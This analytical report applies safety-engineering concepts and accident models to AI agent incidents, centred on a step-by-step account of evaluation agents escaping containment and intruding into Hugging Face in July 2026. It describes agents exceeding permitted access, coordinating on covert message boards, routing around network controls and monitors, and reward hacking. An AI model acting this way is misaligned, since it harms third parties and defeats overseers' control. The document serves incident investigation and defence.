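# Safety engineering for AI agent incidents: layered defence and incident investigation

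## AI agents, incidents and the basic terms of safety engineering

Safety engineering aims to prevent accidents in technical systems and to learn from those that occur. Most of its methods come from chemical plants, airlines and nuclear power stations. Engineers and researchers now apply them to AI agents, which can delete data, leave their test environments, or enter computers that belong to others. A prominent case is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI attributed it to models that OpenAI was evaluating.

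### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on computers and networks as well as produce text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists a browser, a coding environment and accounts, such as a bank account, as typical tools.

A coding task shows how the parts of an agent work together. Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a function that prints delivery dates in the wrong format. The model can only take in and produce text, so the software around it, called the harness (Ezell and colleagues call it scaffolding), opens files for it. The harness combines the agent developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, with the user's request and a description of the available tools, and passes this text to the model. The model returns its reasoning, called its chain of thought, followed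 by a request in a fixed format to read a file. The harness reads the file, adds the contents to the text and runs the model again. In the next rounds the model requests a change to the code and then a test run. One test still fails, so the model requests a second change. When all the tests pass, it requests an upload of the result to the company's code repository.

The reading, editing and testing take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. The upload has to leave the sandbox, so the agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that the repository accepts as proof of permission. The credential is part of the agent and largely determines what it can do outside the sandbox, because the repository checks the credential and not the purpose of the request. Finally, there may be a monitor, a person or program (often a second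 AI model) that reads the agent's actions and sometimes its chain of thought, and can raise an alarm or stop the run.

Any of these parts can fail. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that leaves a bug in place because the harness does not pass on all the error messages. They also cite a real case from 2024, in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. A better model might have avoided those changes, while narrower access would have prevented them whatever the model produced. If an investigator concludes only that "the AI failed", an engineer cannot tell whether to fix the model or restrict the agent's access.

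### Hazard, barrier, near miss, incident

The terms of safety engineering are easiest to learn from a small invented example. A bookseller keeps its orders in a production database, which its live website uses, and has a second copy for testing. An employee asks an agent to delete duplicate orders from the test copy. The agent's credential gives it access to both databases, because an engineer created the credential two years earlier for a job that needed both and nobody revoked it afterwards.

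The shared credential is a latent condition, a weakness present before anything happens, and it did no harm for two years. The hazard arises when the agent starts deleting records while it holds write access to the live orders. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Here those environmental conditions might include two databases with nearly the same name. The definition is practical because the bookseller's engineers can decide whether an agent with a deletion job ever holds write access to live data, even though they cannot foresee every confusion of names.

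A hazard also differs from a risk, which combines the probability of a loss with its severity. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if many people live nearby than if the plant is in the desert. The plant and its hazard may be the same in both places.

Barriers are technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit the sequence of events leading from a hazard to a loss. The bookseller's database blocks any large deletion until a person confirms it. A monitor halts the agent if it connects to the live system, and a nightly backup limits how much data a wrong deletion can destroy. Engineers call this use of several barriers defence in depth, because the failure of one should not by itself cause harm. How much protection the barriers give together depends on whether they can fail for the same reason. If the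 shared credential also opens the backup store, one wrong command could delete both the orders and their copies, which would be a common-cause failure.

Now suppose the agent's deletion command does go to the live database, and the confirmation rule stops it. This is a near miss. It would also be a near miss if there were no such rule and the live server happened to be offline. Both cases fit the Center for Chemical Process Safety's definition, reprinted in the Process Safety Beacon's *Near-misses predict future incidents*, which covers any unplanned sequence that could have done harm under other conditions or if it had gone further. A related entry in the same industry's glossary, AIChE's *Near-Miss Incident*, describes unsafe conditions that set off one or more layers of protection. The difference between the two cases matters to an engineer because the first is some evidence that the barrier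 will work again, while the second was luck and gives no evidence that the barriers work.

In the last version of the story, someone has disabled the confirmation rule for maintenance. The deletion goes through, and the backup restores everything except the last nine hours of orders. This is an incident, meaning an event in which an agent's actions cause harm or unauthorised access. The investigators will list the shared credential, the similar names, the disabled rule and perhaps a vaguely worded request. Each is a contributing factor, a condition that made the incident more likely or worse, whether or not anyone calls it the root cause. The shared credential was also a latent condition before the incident, so both terms apply to it.

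### Where an incident begins

The definitions in widest official use come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, build them on harm. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

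- (a) injury to people or harm to their health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure, in the way it is managed or run;
- (c) breaches of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental rights, workers' rights or intellectual property;
- (d) harm to property, to a community or to the natural environment.

The definition of an AI hazard differs only in that what took place need not have caused harm, as long as it "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions and sets out a common reporting form with 29 criteria.

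The OECD defines "hazard" more broadly than engineers do. Perset and Aranda include near misses, as well as elements of a system's design, training and operating context. In the bookseller's case, the old credential, the agent's write access and the blocked deletion would all be AI hazards under this definition. From here on, this report uses "hazard" in the narrower engineering sense, except when discussing the OECD's term.

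An agent might escape its sandbox during a test, reach the open internet, change nothing there and be back under control within the hour. None of the four harms appears to have occurred, but the escape could plausibly have led to one of them, so it is an AI hazard. It may also be an incident, because Perset and Aranda count financial harm and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. A developer that has to stop its work, pay investigators and explain itself to customers has arguably suffered both. Perset and Aranda set no minimum amount of harm for an incident, and they have a separate category, the serious AI incident, for grave cases.

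The OECD's monitor of AI news suggests that the distinction between actual and potential harm is hard to apply consistently when the event is a failure of containment. An entry of 21 July 2026, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has the label "incident" on the ground that the intrusion disrupted critical infrastructure, although harm to property seems the more natural category. Ten days later another entry, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), received the label "hazard" because no harm had materialised, although the summary on the same page mentions breaches at Hugging Face and a second company, Modal. Neither label is an official OECD view. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models classify each event and the news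 articles about it, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.

Other collections use different criteria. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database accepts alleged "near harm" as well as harm. In the database's *Incident 1613* (2026), evaluators at Anthropic instructed an early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview to get past a sandbox's network restrictions and contact a researcher. It did so, and then posted details of the escape on several public websites, which nobody had requested. The editors count only the posting as an incident, not the escape. Their test in this case is whether people had asked for the action, which is not part of the OECD's definition.

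These differences have legal consequences. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires a "serious incident" to be reported only when harm has occurred. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A harmless escape may fall outside both laws and go unrecorded publicly. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect them.

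The working definition above rightly treats unauthorised access as an incident in itself. The owner of a computer system usually discovers an intrusion before finding out what was taken or altered, and may never find that out. If the definition required proof of damage, the investigation would start only after much of the evidence had gone.

### What the older disciplines were built to do

Process safety developed around plants that handle flammable, explosive or poisonous substances, and it aims to prevent accidents in the process itself. Its engineers identify which deviations could release the substance and set up barriers against each one. Leveson (2013) observes that traditional hazard analysis techniques rest on reliability theory, the mathematics of how often components break, and were designed for accidents caused by component failure. Nuclear safety has a similar aim but is stricter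 about requiring protections to overlap. Physical barriers separate radioactive material from workers, the public and the environment, and further equipment and procedures protect those barriers, so that if one protection fails, others can compensate before anyone is harmed. For example, the operator of a nuclear plant has to prevent fires, detect and extinguish those that start, and still be able to shut the reactor down safely if one keeps burning.

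Aviation investigators start with an accident or a near miss and try to explain it well enough to prevent the next one. To do this, they have to look beyond the pilot's last mistake. Ezell and colleagues describe the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which investigators use to sort causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, the supervision, and the influence of the organisation. They may trace a wrong cockpit setting to a tired crew, then to the roster, and finally to the airline's staffing policy. Investigators also compare many reports, because a pattern across fifty flights can be impossible to see in any one of them.

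### Two tasks, and an assumption behind both

Preventing harm with layers and learning from failures are separate tasks. To prevent harm, engineers start from a hazard and work forward. In the bookseller's case, they would ask what stands between the agent and the live orders, how often each barrier can be expected to fail, and whether one fault could disable several. To learn from a failure, they start from the event and work backward, using logs, settings and interviews. They would ask why a two-year-old credential still opened both databases and who knew that the confirmation rule was off. The answers to both sets of questions depend on some general idea of how accidents happen, which engineers call an accident model.

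The tasks depend on each other. Investigations reveal the latent conditions that the next set of barriers has to allow for, but better barriers leave fewer incidents to investigate. This is why safety-critical industries take near misses so seriously. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from such industries and lists seven choices in designing a reporting system, including the degree to which a risk has materialised.

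Many of these methods assume that parts fail at random or that people make mistakes. A corroded valve leaks because of its age and what flows through it, and if it holds, a second valve further down the pipe does not become more likely to leak. An AI agent, however, pursues a goal. When a barrier stops it, the model receives the refusal as text, and its next output may be an attempt by another route. The failures of different barriers are then no longer independent, and they will tend to occur where the protection is weakest.

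Tests provide evidence of such behaviour. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents planned, in its chain of thought, to pass by skipping the checks on its code. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The same research found that strong training pressure against such reasoning could lead models to hide the behaviour. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would then be a less effective barrier, and its operators might not notice.

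The contrast with industry has limits, though. The agent that left its user's computer unusable had no barrier to get round, and ordinary methods for handling errors fit that case well. People in factories also have goals and go round safeguards that slow them down. Safety engineers no longer look only for broken parts. With Leveson's method, they look for causes in which no part has failed, and slides on the method from INCOSE, the professional society of systems engineers, include intentional losses among those to prevent. It is still unclear how well methods built for random faults and human error work for an agent that can search for a way round a barrier, and in particular whether anyone can give that barrier a meaningful failure rate.

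## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, step by step

In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI got past a series of barriers and spent a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems. There are three detailed accounts of the intrusion. Hugging Face published a short disclosure and later a technical timeline, whose summary appears in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside view of how the agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

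Hugging Face could reconstruct only what happened on its own systems and on one outside machine. Wijk and colleagues read messages and transcripts that were almost all from 7 to 13 July, and they did not check OpenAI's report. OpenAI is therefore the only source for most events before July. All times below are in UTC.

### The evaluation environment

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI gave each run its own container, a type of sandbox, with a command line, a browser and a tool for installing programs. It controlled network access separately from the container. Some runs had no internet access, while others allowed limited browsing or software installation.

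Software packages normally come from public servers on the internet. To keep the containers from contacting these directly, OpenAI ran its own package server, using JFrog's Artifactory software, which fetched packages and passed them on to the containers. Some runs could also read web pages through a "web cache", a service that fetched pages under central rules.

OpenAI deliberately had many runs share one credential for the package server, Artifactory. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, JFrog did not design Artifactory to hide one user's activity from another, so agents that OpenAI intended to keep apart could see traces of each other's work.

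OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous cyber requests from customers, to measure what the models could do without them. The runs also lacked the system prompts that OpenAI uses in its products and the automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before the harness carries them out. OpenAI monitored chains of thought mainly when its own staff used agents for coding, and much less in research runs. Containment therefore had to provide most of the protection.

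### Early signs, April to June

The first signs came from training runs. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to Google Drive documents it could not open. It tried and failed to reach them through the package server, leaving a file there. OpenAI's narrative starts with this file, but the event table at the end of the same report dates the first file from an agent to 20 April, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.

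On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database file, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential allowed them to write to the server, so they did not need to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI calls the collection of notes a message board. Also on 13 May, an agent from the same experiment, which had access to the web cache, looked for the file on Hugging Face and used a stranger's login token already exposed on the internet.

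Agents reached the internet by two routes on 26 May. Some went through the package server, partly by using information from the board. Others, in an unrelated research run, went through the web cache, used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a small program there to relay their requests. OpenAI has found no evidence that this second group was connected to the July intrusion.

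Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, but the activity continued. OpenAI's event table lists another outside request through the package server on 4 June and a two-way exchange between agents on a second copy of the server on 17 June.

### The compromise of the package server, 26 June to 7 July

On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights on the package server. Within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts, and from 29 June they could run their own commands on the server. At least one of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents and did not intend to release. Agents running on the same model later carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

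On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also recognised that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

A week later, late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package server overloaded it and interrupted their work. The next day responders found the unauthorised accounts and opened a security incident. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server went into service at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI had blocked the requests that led to administrator rights and no longer gave new runs the shared credential. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed that day. OpenAI reported the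 flaw to JFrog and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

It is less clear what OpenAI knew about the message board by then. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had cleared the board by 6 July and believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware of the board or its significance, although the 27 June responders had identified it. Both accounts can be true if the rebuild removed the notes and nobody explained to those leaders what the notes had been. In either case, OpenAI had repaired a particular flaw, and the package server still stood between the agents and the internet.

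### Out of the sandbox, 8 to 10 July

Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild. Wijk and colleagues date the start of the ExploitGym runs to 7 July in one passage and 8 July in another. The earlier date fits better with a connection six minutes after midnight.

By 16:01 that day, agents were also leaving each other messages on the new server, using a different mechanism. They needed only permission to install packages to use the board that became the main one. Wijk and colleagues place its first message on the evening of 8 July, about five hours after a smaller board had appeared. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Those running on the research model had already been exposed to this kind of channel, because OpenAI had trained the model while the earlier board and the earlier route to the internet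 were open.

On 9 July two agents independently gained root access (full control) on the virtual machine that hosted their containers. One of them then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent reached the internet through the package server instead.

The agents also operated from a machine outside OpenAI. At 08:30 on 9 July, they ran their first command on a customer's application hosted by Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the system had ties to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. Modal says its own platform remained intact. Hugging Face's timeline, as Schneier quotes it, begins six hours earlier, at 02:28, possibly because Hugging Face worked largely from logs on this machine and included submissions to the application as well as commands.

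That evening agents found a leaked login for a user's account at another company, a software package host that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They used the account to store files and credentials. At 09:41 on 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the board for others to use.

### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

Hugging Face uses machines called workers to process the datasets its users upload. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, a worker opened a dataset that an agent had prepared, and the worker returned confidential settings, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The credentials were on the message board by 05:04. According to Wijk and colleagues, hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined in after a second agent reproduced the result.

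An agent ran its first command on a worker at 16:07. By late evening the agents held credentials for Hugging Face's private code, internal network and messaging service, and one agent had root access on a production node, a machine that runs workers. According to OpenAI, the agents went from the first command on a single worker to administrative and host-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours.

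Saturday 11 July was the busiest day. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a company blog post about the 27 July timeline, 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 reconstructed actions took place that day, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. Messages on the board also peaked on Saturday. Wijk and colleagues do not know why many runs ended at the same moment around the start of 12 July, including those of all the agents they had identified as central coordinators of the attack.

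On Sunday the remaining agents downloaded a private 731 MB CyberGym file, and late that evening they connected the machine at Modal to Hugging Face's internal network. Shortly after midnight they copied private source code. On Monday 13 July they changed a private code repository and submitted the change as a draft, but it never reached Hugging Face's production systems. The same morning, agents again obtained administrator rights on OpenAI's package server.

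MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the intruder was inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a route. The last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction occurred at 14:14 on 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off access.

### Detection, disclosure and the link to OpenAI

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its monitoring uses language models to sort security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the compromise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had closed the entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model the system used.

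OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server. The activity came from agents running on a different internal model. They had found key material that the earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator rights. OpenAI does not count this episode as part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

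The agents went further into OpenAI's systems that afternoon. At 14:43 they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a central store. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they had broken out of the package server's container to the machine running it. At 17:34 one agent solved the test OpenAI had set it. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs three minutes later.

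OpenAI's report is again inconsistent here. According to its event table, responders stopped runs on 19 July, but according to its introduction, the first containment measures came on 20 July. OpenAI may be counting only the broader measures of 20 July, when it blocked ExploitGym completely and removed the package server from the research environment.

The connection between the two cases emerged on 20 July, when responders found credentials for Hugging Face among files from the account at Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them in its response to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the same account, based on a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference in August. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage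 account in its own investigation, which made a coincidence very unlikely.

On 21 July, OpenAI publicly described the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The August report instead describes the second model as a research prototype, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had shut down all models of that family by the end of July.

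### The extent of the damage

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained root access on at least one node and downloaded four private code repositories. They had administrator-equivalent rights in one cluster, though OpenAI also describes this access as read-only. In another cluster, they created a container with access to the host machine. They also took credentials for several cloud services.

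In its first disclosure, Hugging Face mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and said it was still checking customer data. According to the later timeline, as Schneier quotes it, the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, and had read operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

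Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, so only a small minority joined the board. The counts are approximate because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to sort the material, which was missing a small part of the communication. Hugging Face describes a single agent, but it saw one campaign from one outside machine and could not easily have told how many runs were behind it.

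The accounts also disagree about the purpose of the intrusion. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the test solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

There may be other cases that nobody outside OpenAI has examined. California has sued the company over the intrusion. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public.

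### The barriers at each stage

The table is based on OpenAI's report for OpenAI's barriers and on all three accounts for Hugging Face's. On 9 July, the control on direct connections worked as OpenAI had designed it to, but the package server provided a way around it. Several other barriers depended on that server.

| Barrier | Purpose | April to 25 June | 26 June to 7 July | 8 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July |
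|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container and virtual machine | Confine each agent to its own environment | No dated breach | No dated breach | Gave way to two agents on 9 July | Package server's container gave way; OpenAI then required a virtual-machine sandbox for every run |
| Separation between runs | Keep agents from influencing each other | Notes between agents from 12 May | Message board in use until the outage | New boards from 8 July | OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents used for messages |
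| Control of direct internet connections | Block contact with outside addresses | Agents went round it on 26 May | No change reported | Refused an agent on 9 July, which then went round it | OpenAI at first denied all outbound access |
| Package server as the route for software | Supply packages without opening the internet to agents | Became a route out on 26 May | Refused three outside requests after the rebuild | Route out again from 8 July | OpenAI removed it from the research environment |
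| Access rights on the package server | Limit agents to fetching packages | Shared credential also allowed notes | Gave way on 26 June; OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new runs | Gave way again on 13 July | Gave way again on 19 July; OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts |
| Web cache | Give some runs web access under central rules | Agents used it on 26 May to write to Hugging Face | No role reported | No role reported | OpenAI sharply reduced access to it |
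| Production classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviewer | Steer the model and block dangerous requests and actions | Often absent from research runs | Off in the cyber evaluations | Off | Off; OpenAI blocked ExploitGym itself |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Detect misconduct in the model's reasoning | Mainly for internal coding | Mainly for internal coding | Mainly for internal coding | OpenAI extended it to research runs afterwards |
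| OpenAI's security monitoring and response | Detect and stop intrusions | A team saw the board and internet access in late May; both continued | Alert on 27 June, run continued; alert on 5 July, server rebuilt | No alert reported | Alert at 12:03 on 19 July; responders began stopping runs at 17:37 |
| Hugging Face's dataset processing | Read uploaded data without exposing the worker | Not involved | Not involved | Gave way on 11 July | Hugging Face had closed the entry routes by 16 July |
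| Hugging Face's internal access rights | Limit what an intruder can reach from one worker | Not involved | Not involved | Refused some requests but gave way to others from 11 July | Hugging Face had replaced affected credentials by 16 July |
| Hugging Face's detection and response | Discover intruders and remove them | Not involved | Not involved | Detected the intrusion; Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July | Findings helped OpenAI to make the link |

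## Accident models and the place they give an AI agent

An accident model affects what an investigator finds. Leveson illustrates this in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* with the loss of an airliner near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot typed R into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo, but R stood for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes the entry or the turn, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them, including a hurried pilot, a chart that did not match the computer's database, poor training and the lack of an international standard. Each explanation is logically sufficient, but an investigator who stops at the pilot will recommend different changes from one who goes on to examine the chart.

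OpenAI provided a package server so that agents could install software without contacting the internet directly. Agents used it to post messages to each other, and then to get out of their restricted environment. Here too there is a choice of repair, because four well-known accident models each suggest a different one.

### Heinrich's dominoes

H. W. Heinrich worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that he had reviewed 75,000 cases of injury and illness, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. He pictured an injury as the last of five dominoes. The first four are the worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault such as carelessness, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, and the accident itself. Heinrich wrote in the book's second edition that these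 factors always occur in this order and that the fall of the first domino brings down the whole row (quoted in Hopkins, *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, 2023).

Heinrich proposed removing the third domino, because an engineer cannot change a worker's ancestry but can put a guard on a machine or forbid a dangerous practice. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) reports that he blamed 88% of accidents on unsafe acts. That figure may be unreliable, because most of his cases came from plant managers, who had reasons to blame the worker and not the plant. Hopkins also finds the theory contradictory, because the domino model implies that each step leads to the next, while Heinrich admits that a careless person may never act unsafely and that an unsafe act may injure nobody.

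At the package server, the third domino is the agents' exploitation of a software flaw. An engineer following Heinrich would close the flaw, and might also train the model not to exploit such flaws. OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July was mostly of this kind, and agents soon got out again through a separate, previously unknown flaw. Leveson cites the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's explanation that once everyday work has created the conditions for an accident, another trigger can still set it off after the first is removed.

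### Reason's Swiss cheese

James Reason, a British psychologist, studied everyday slips before he studied accidents. In the early 1970s he spooned cat food into his teapot while a hungry cat howled, and he began to collect similar errors. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how he moved from such errors to whole organisations, partly under the influence of inquiries into the disasters of the 1980s. In 1987, he and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched the first version of what became the Swiss cheese model on a paper napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes to represent defences, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an air safety investigator, later suggested the comparison with cheese.

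In Reason's Swiss cheese model, each slice is a barrier and each hole is a weakness in it. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by the people operating the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers create and which may lie dormant for years. Reason compared latent conditions to pathogens in a body. He thought that people high in an organisation could create more of them than people lower down, and that an organisation could find them before an accident, whereas active failures are hard to predict. He therefore recommended finding and removing latent conditions. He first called them latent errors, but Wreathall persuaded him to change the term because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake.

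The shared credential at OpenAI fits Wreathall's point because it had an ordinary purpose, installing packages. An engineer using Reason's model would review decisions such as sharing a credential before each evaluation, and add barriers that do not depend on the package server. OpenAI has since planned two separate layers of network isolation for risky runs, one at the sandbox and one at the larger group of machines around it.

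Reason himself wrote in 1997 that the emphasis on causes remote from the accident might have gone too far. An investigator who looked only at weak defences here would learn little about the agents' tendency to search for a way through them. OpenAI found that this probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that organisations could remove enough of these weaknesses. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that small failures will eventually combine into an accident nobody foresaw in any system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling if one step follows another so fast, and with so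 little slack, that people have no time to intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

Adding barriers may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. Leveson cites an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software in case one failed. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, which was more complex than the control software itself. Perrow recommended simplifying systems, loosening their coupling, and abandoning technologies whose possible catastrophes outweigh their benefits. He put nuclear power in this third group.

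The message board is a good example of an interaction that nobody planned. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes the models generalised from this training and improvised their own channels where the tool was absent. The package server, with its shared credential, gave them a place to write. The training and the server each had a sensible purpose. An engineer following Perrow would cut the connection between runs, for instance by giving each run its own fixed set of packages and no shared server. OpenAI removed the server from its research environment only after the intrusion.

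Tight coupling fits the episode less well, so Perrow's theory explains why the incident was a surprise better than why the response was delayed. Responders had a week between the alert of 27 June and the server's collapse on 4 July, and they could have stopped the run at any point. Events moved too fast for human judgement only later, inside Hugging Face, where a delay of hours mattered.

### Leveson's STAMP

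Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from accidents in which nothing breaks. Her example is a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. A catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer was only beginning to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air. More reliable parts would not have prevented the accident, because every part worked as designed.

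Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens, but cannot call the valve safe without knowing what it is connected to. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident results from inadequate control. People and software at each level of an organisation must enforce constraints on the level below, and they need feedback to know whether the constraints hold. Component failures are among the disturbances that the controls should handle. The remedy is to find out why the controls did not enforce the constraint, and to redesign them. Leveson (2026) later argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that older tools such as fault trees rest on assumptions about causes that are "no longer complete".

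For the package server, the constraint might be that no agent may reach the internet or another run except through a channel that OpenAI has approved and can observe. Even a perfectly secure server would not have enforced this constraint, because the agents could write notes with a valid credential. Staff had feedback when they noticed the message board in late May and again on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what it meant. An engineer using STAMP would decide who must receive such a warning and who has the authority to act on it. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation and who may pause a run. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

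Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who defends Reason, considers Leveson's STAMP very similar to Reason's model and thinks she exaggerates the difference. For this episode he is partly right, since both models lead the investigator from the server to decisions in the organisation. There, an investigator using Reason's model looks for a weakness in a defence, such as the credential, while one using STAMP may look for a warning that reached someone without the authority or understanding to use it, even though every defence was working as specified.

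### Component, operator or adversary

None of the four authors had to classify an AI agent. In their examples, machines break or follow their specifications, workers make mistakes or cut corners, and saboteurs are rare. Whether a company treats an agent as a machine, a worker or a saboteur affects which specialists it calls in after an incident.

If the agent is a component that malfunctions, the company needs reliability testing. Engineers specify the correct behaviour, run the agent many times, count the failures and compare versions. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. With the instructions and harness of its ChatGPT product, the rate could be more than a hundred times lower than in the research setup. Such measurements are useful, but they depend so heavily on the setup that a rate from one setting may be worthless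 in another.

The agents may not have malfunctioned. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent obtained root access to its environment, changed the time and received a positive reward. Its behaviour met the criterion used in training, though not the one its developers had in mind. Leveson had already criticised fault trees with boxes labelled "Software Fails", because software involved in an accident has usually done what its engineers intended. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent inside an AI company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. For similar reasons, they decided against fault trees and related techniques, which trace harm to failed parts and may miss hazards that arise from interactions between working ones. They also rejected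 numerical risk models, because there is no established way to divide a loss of control into steps and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate the probabilities.

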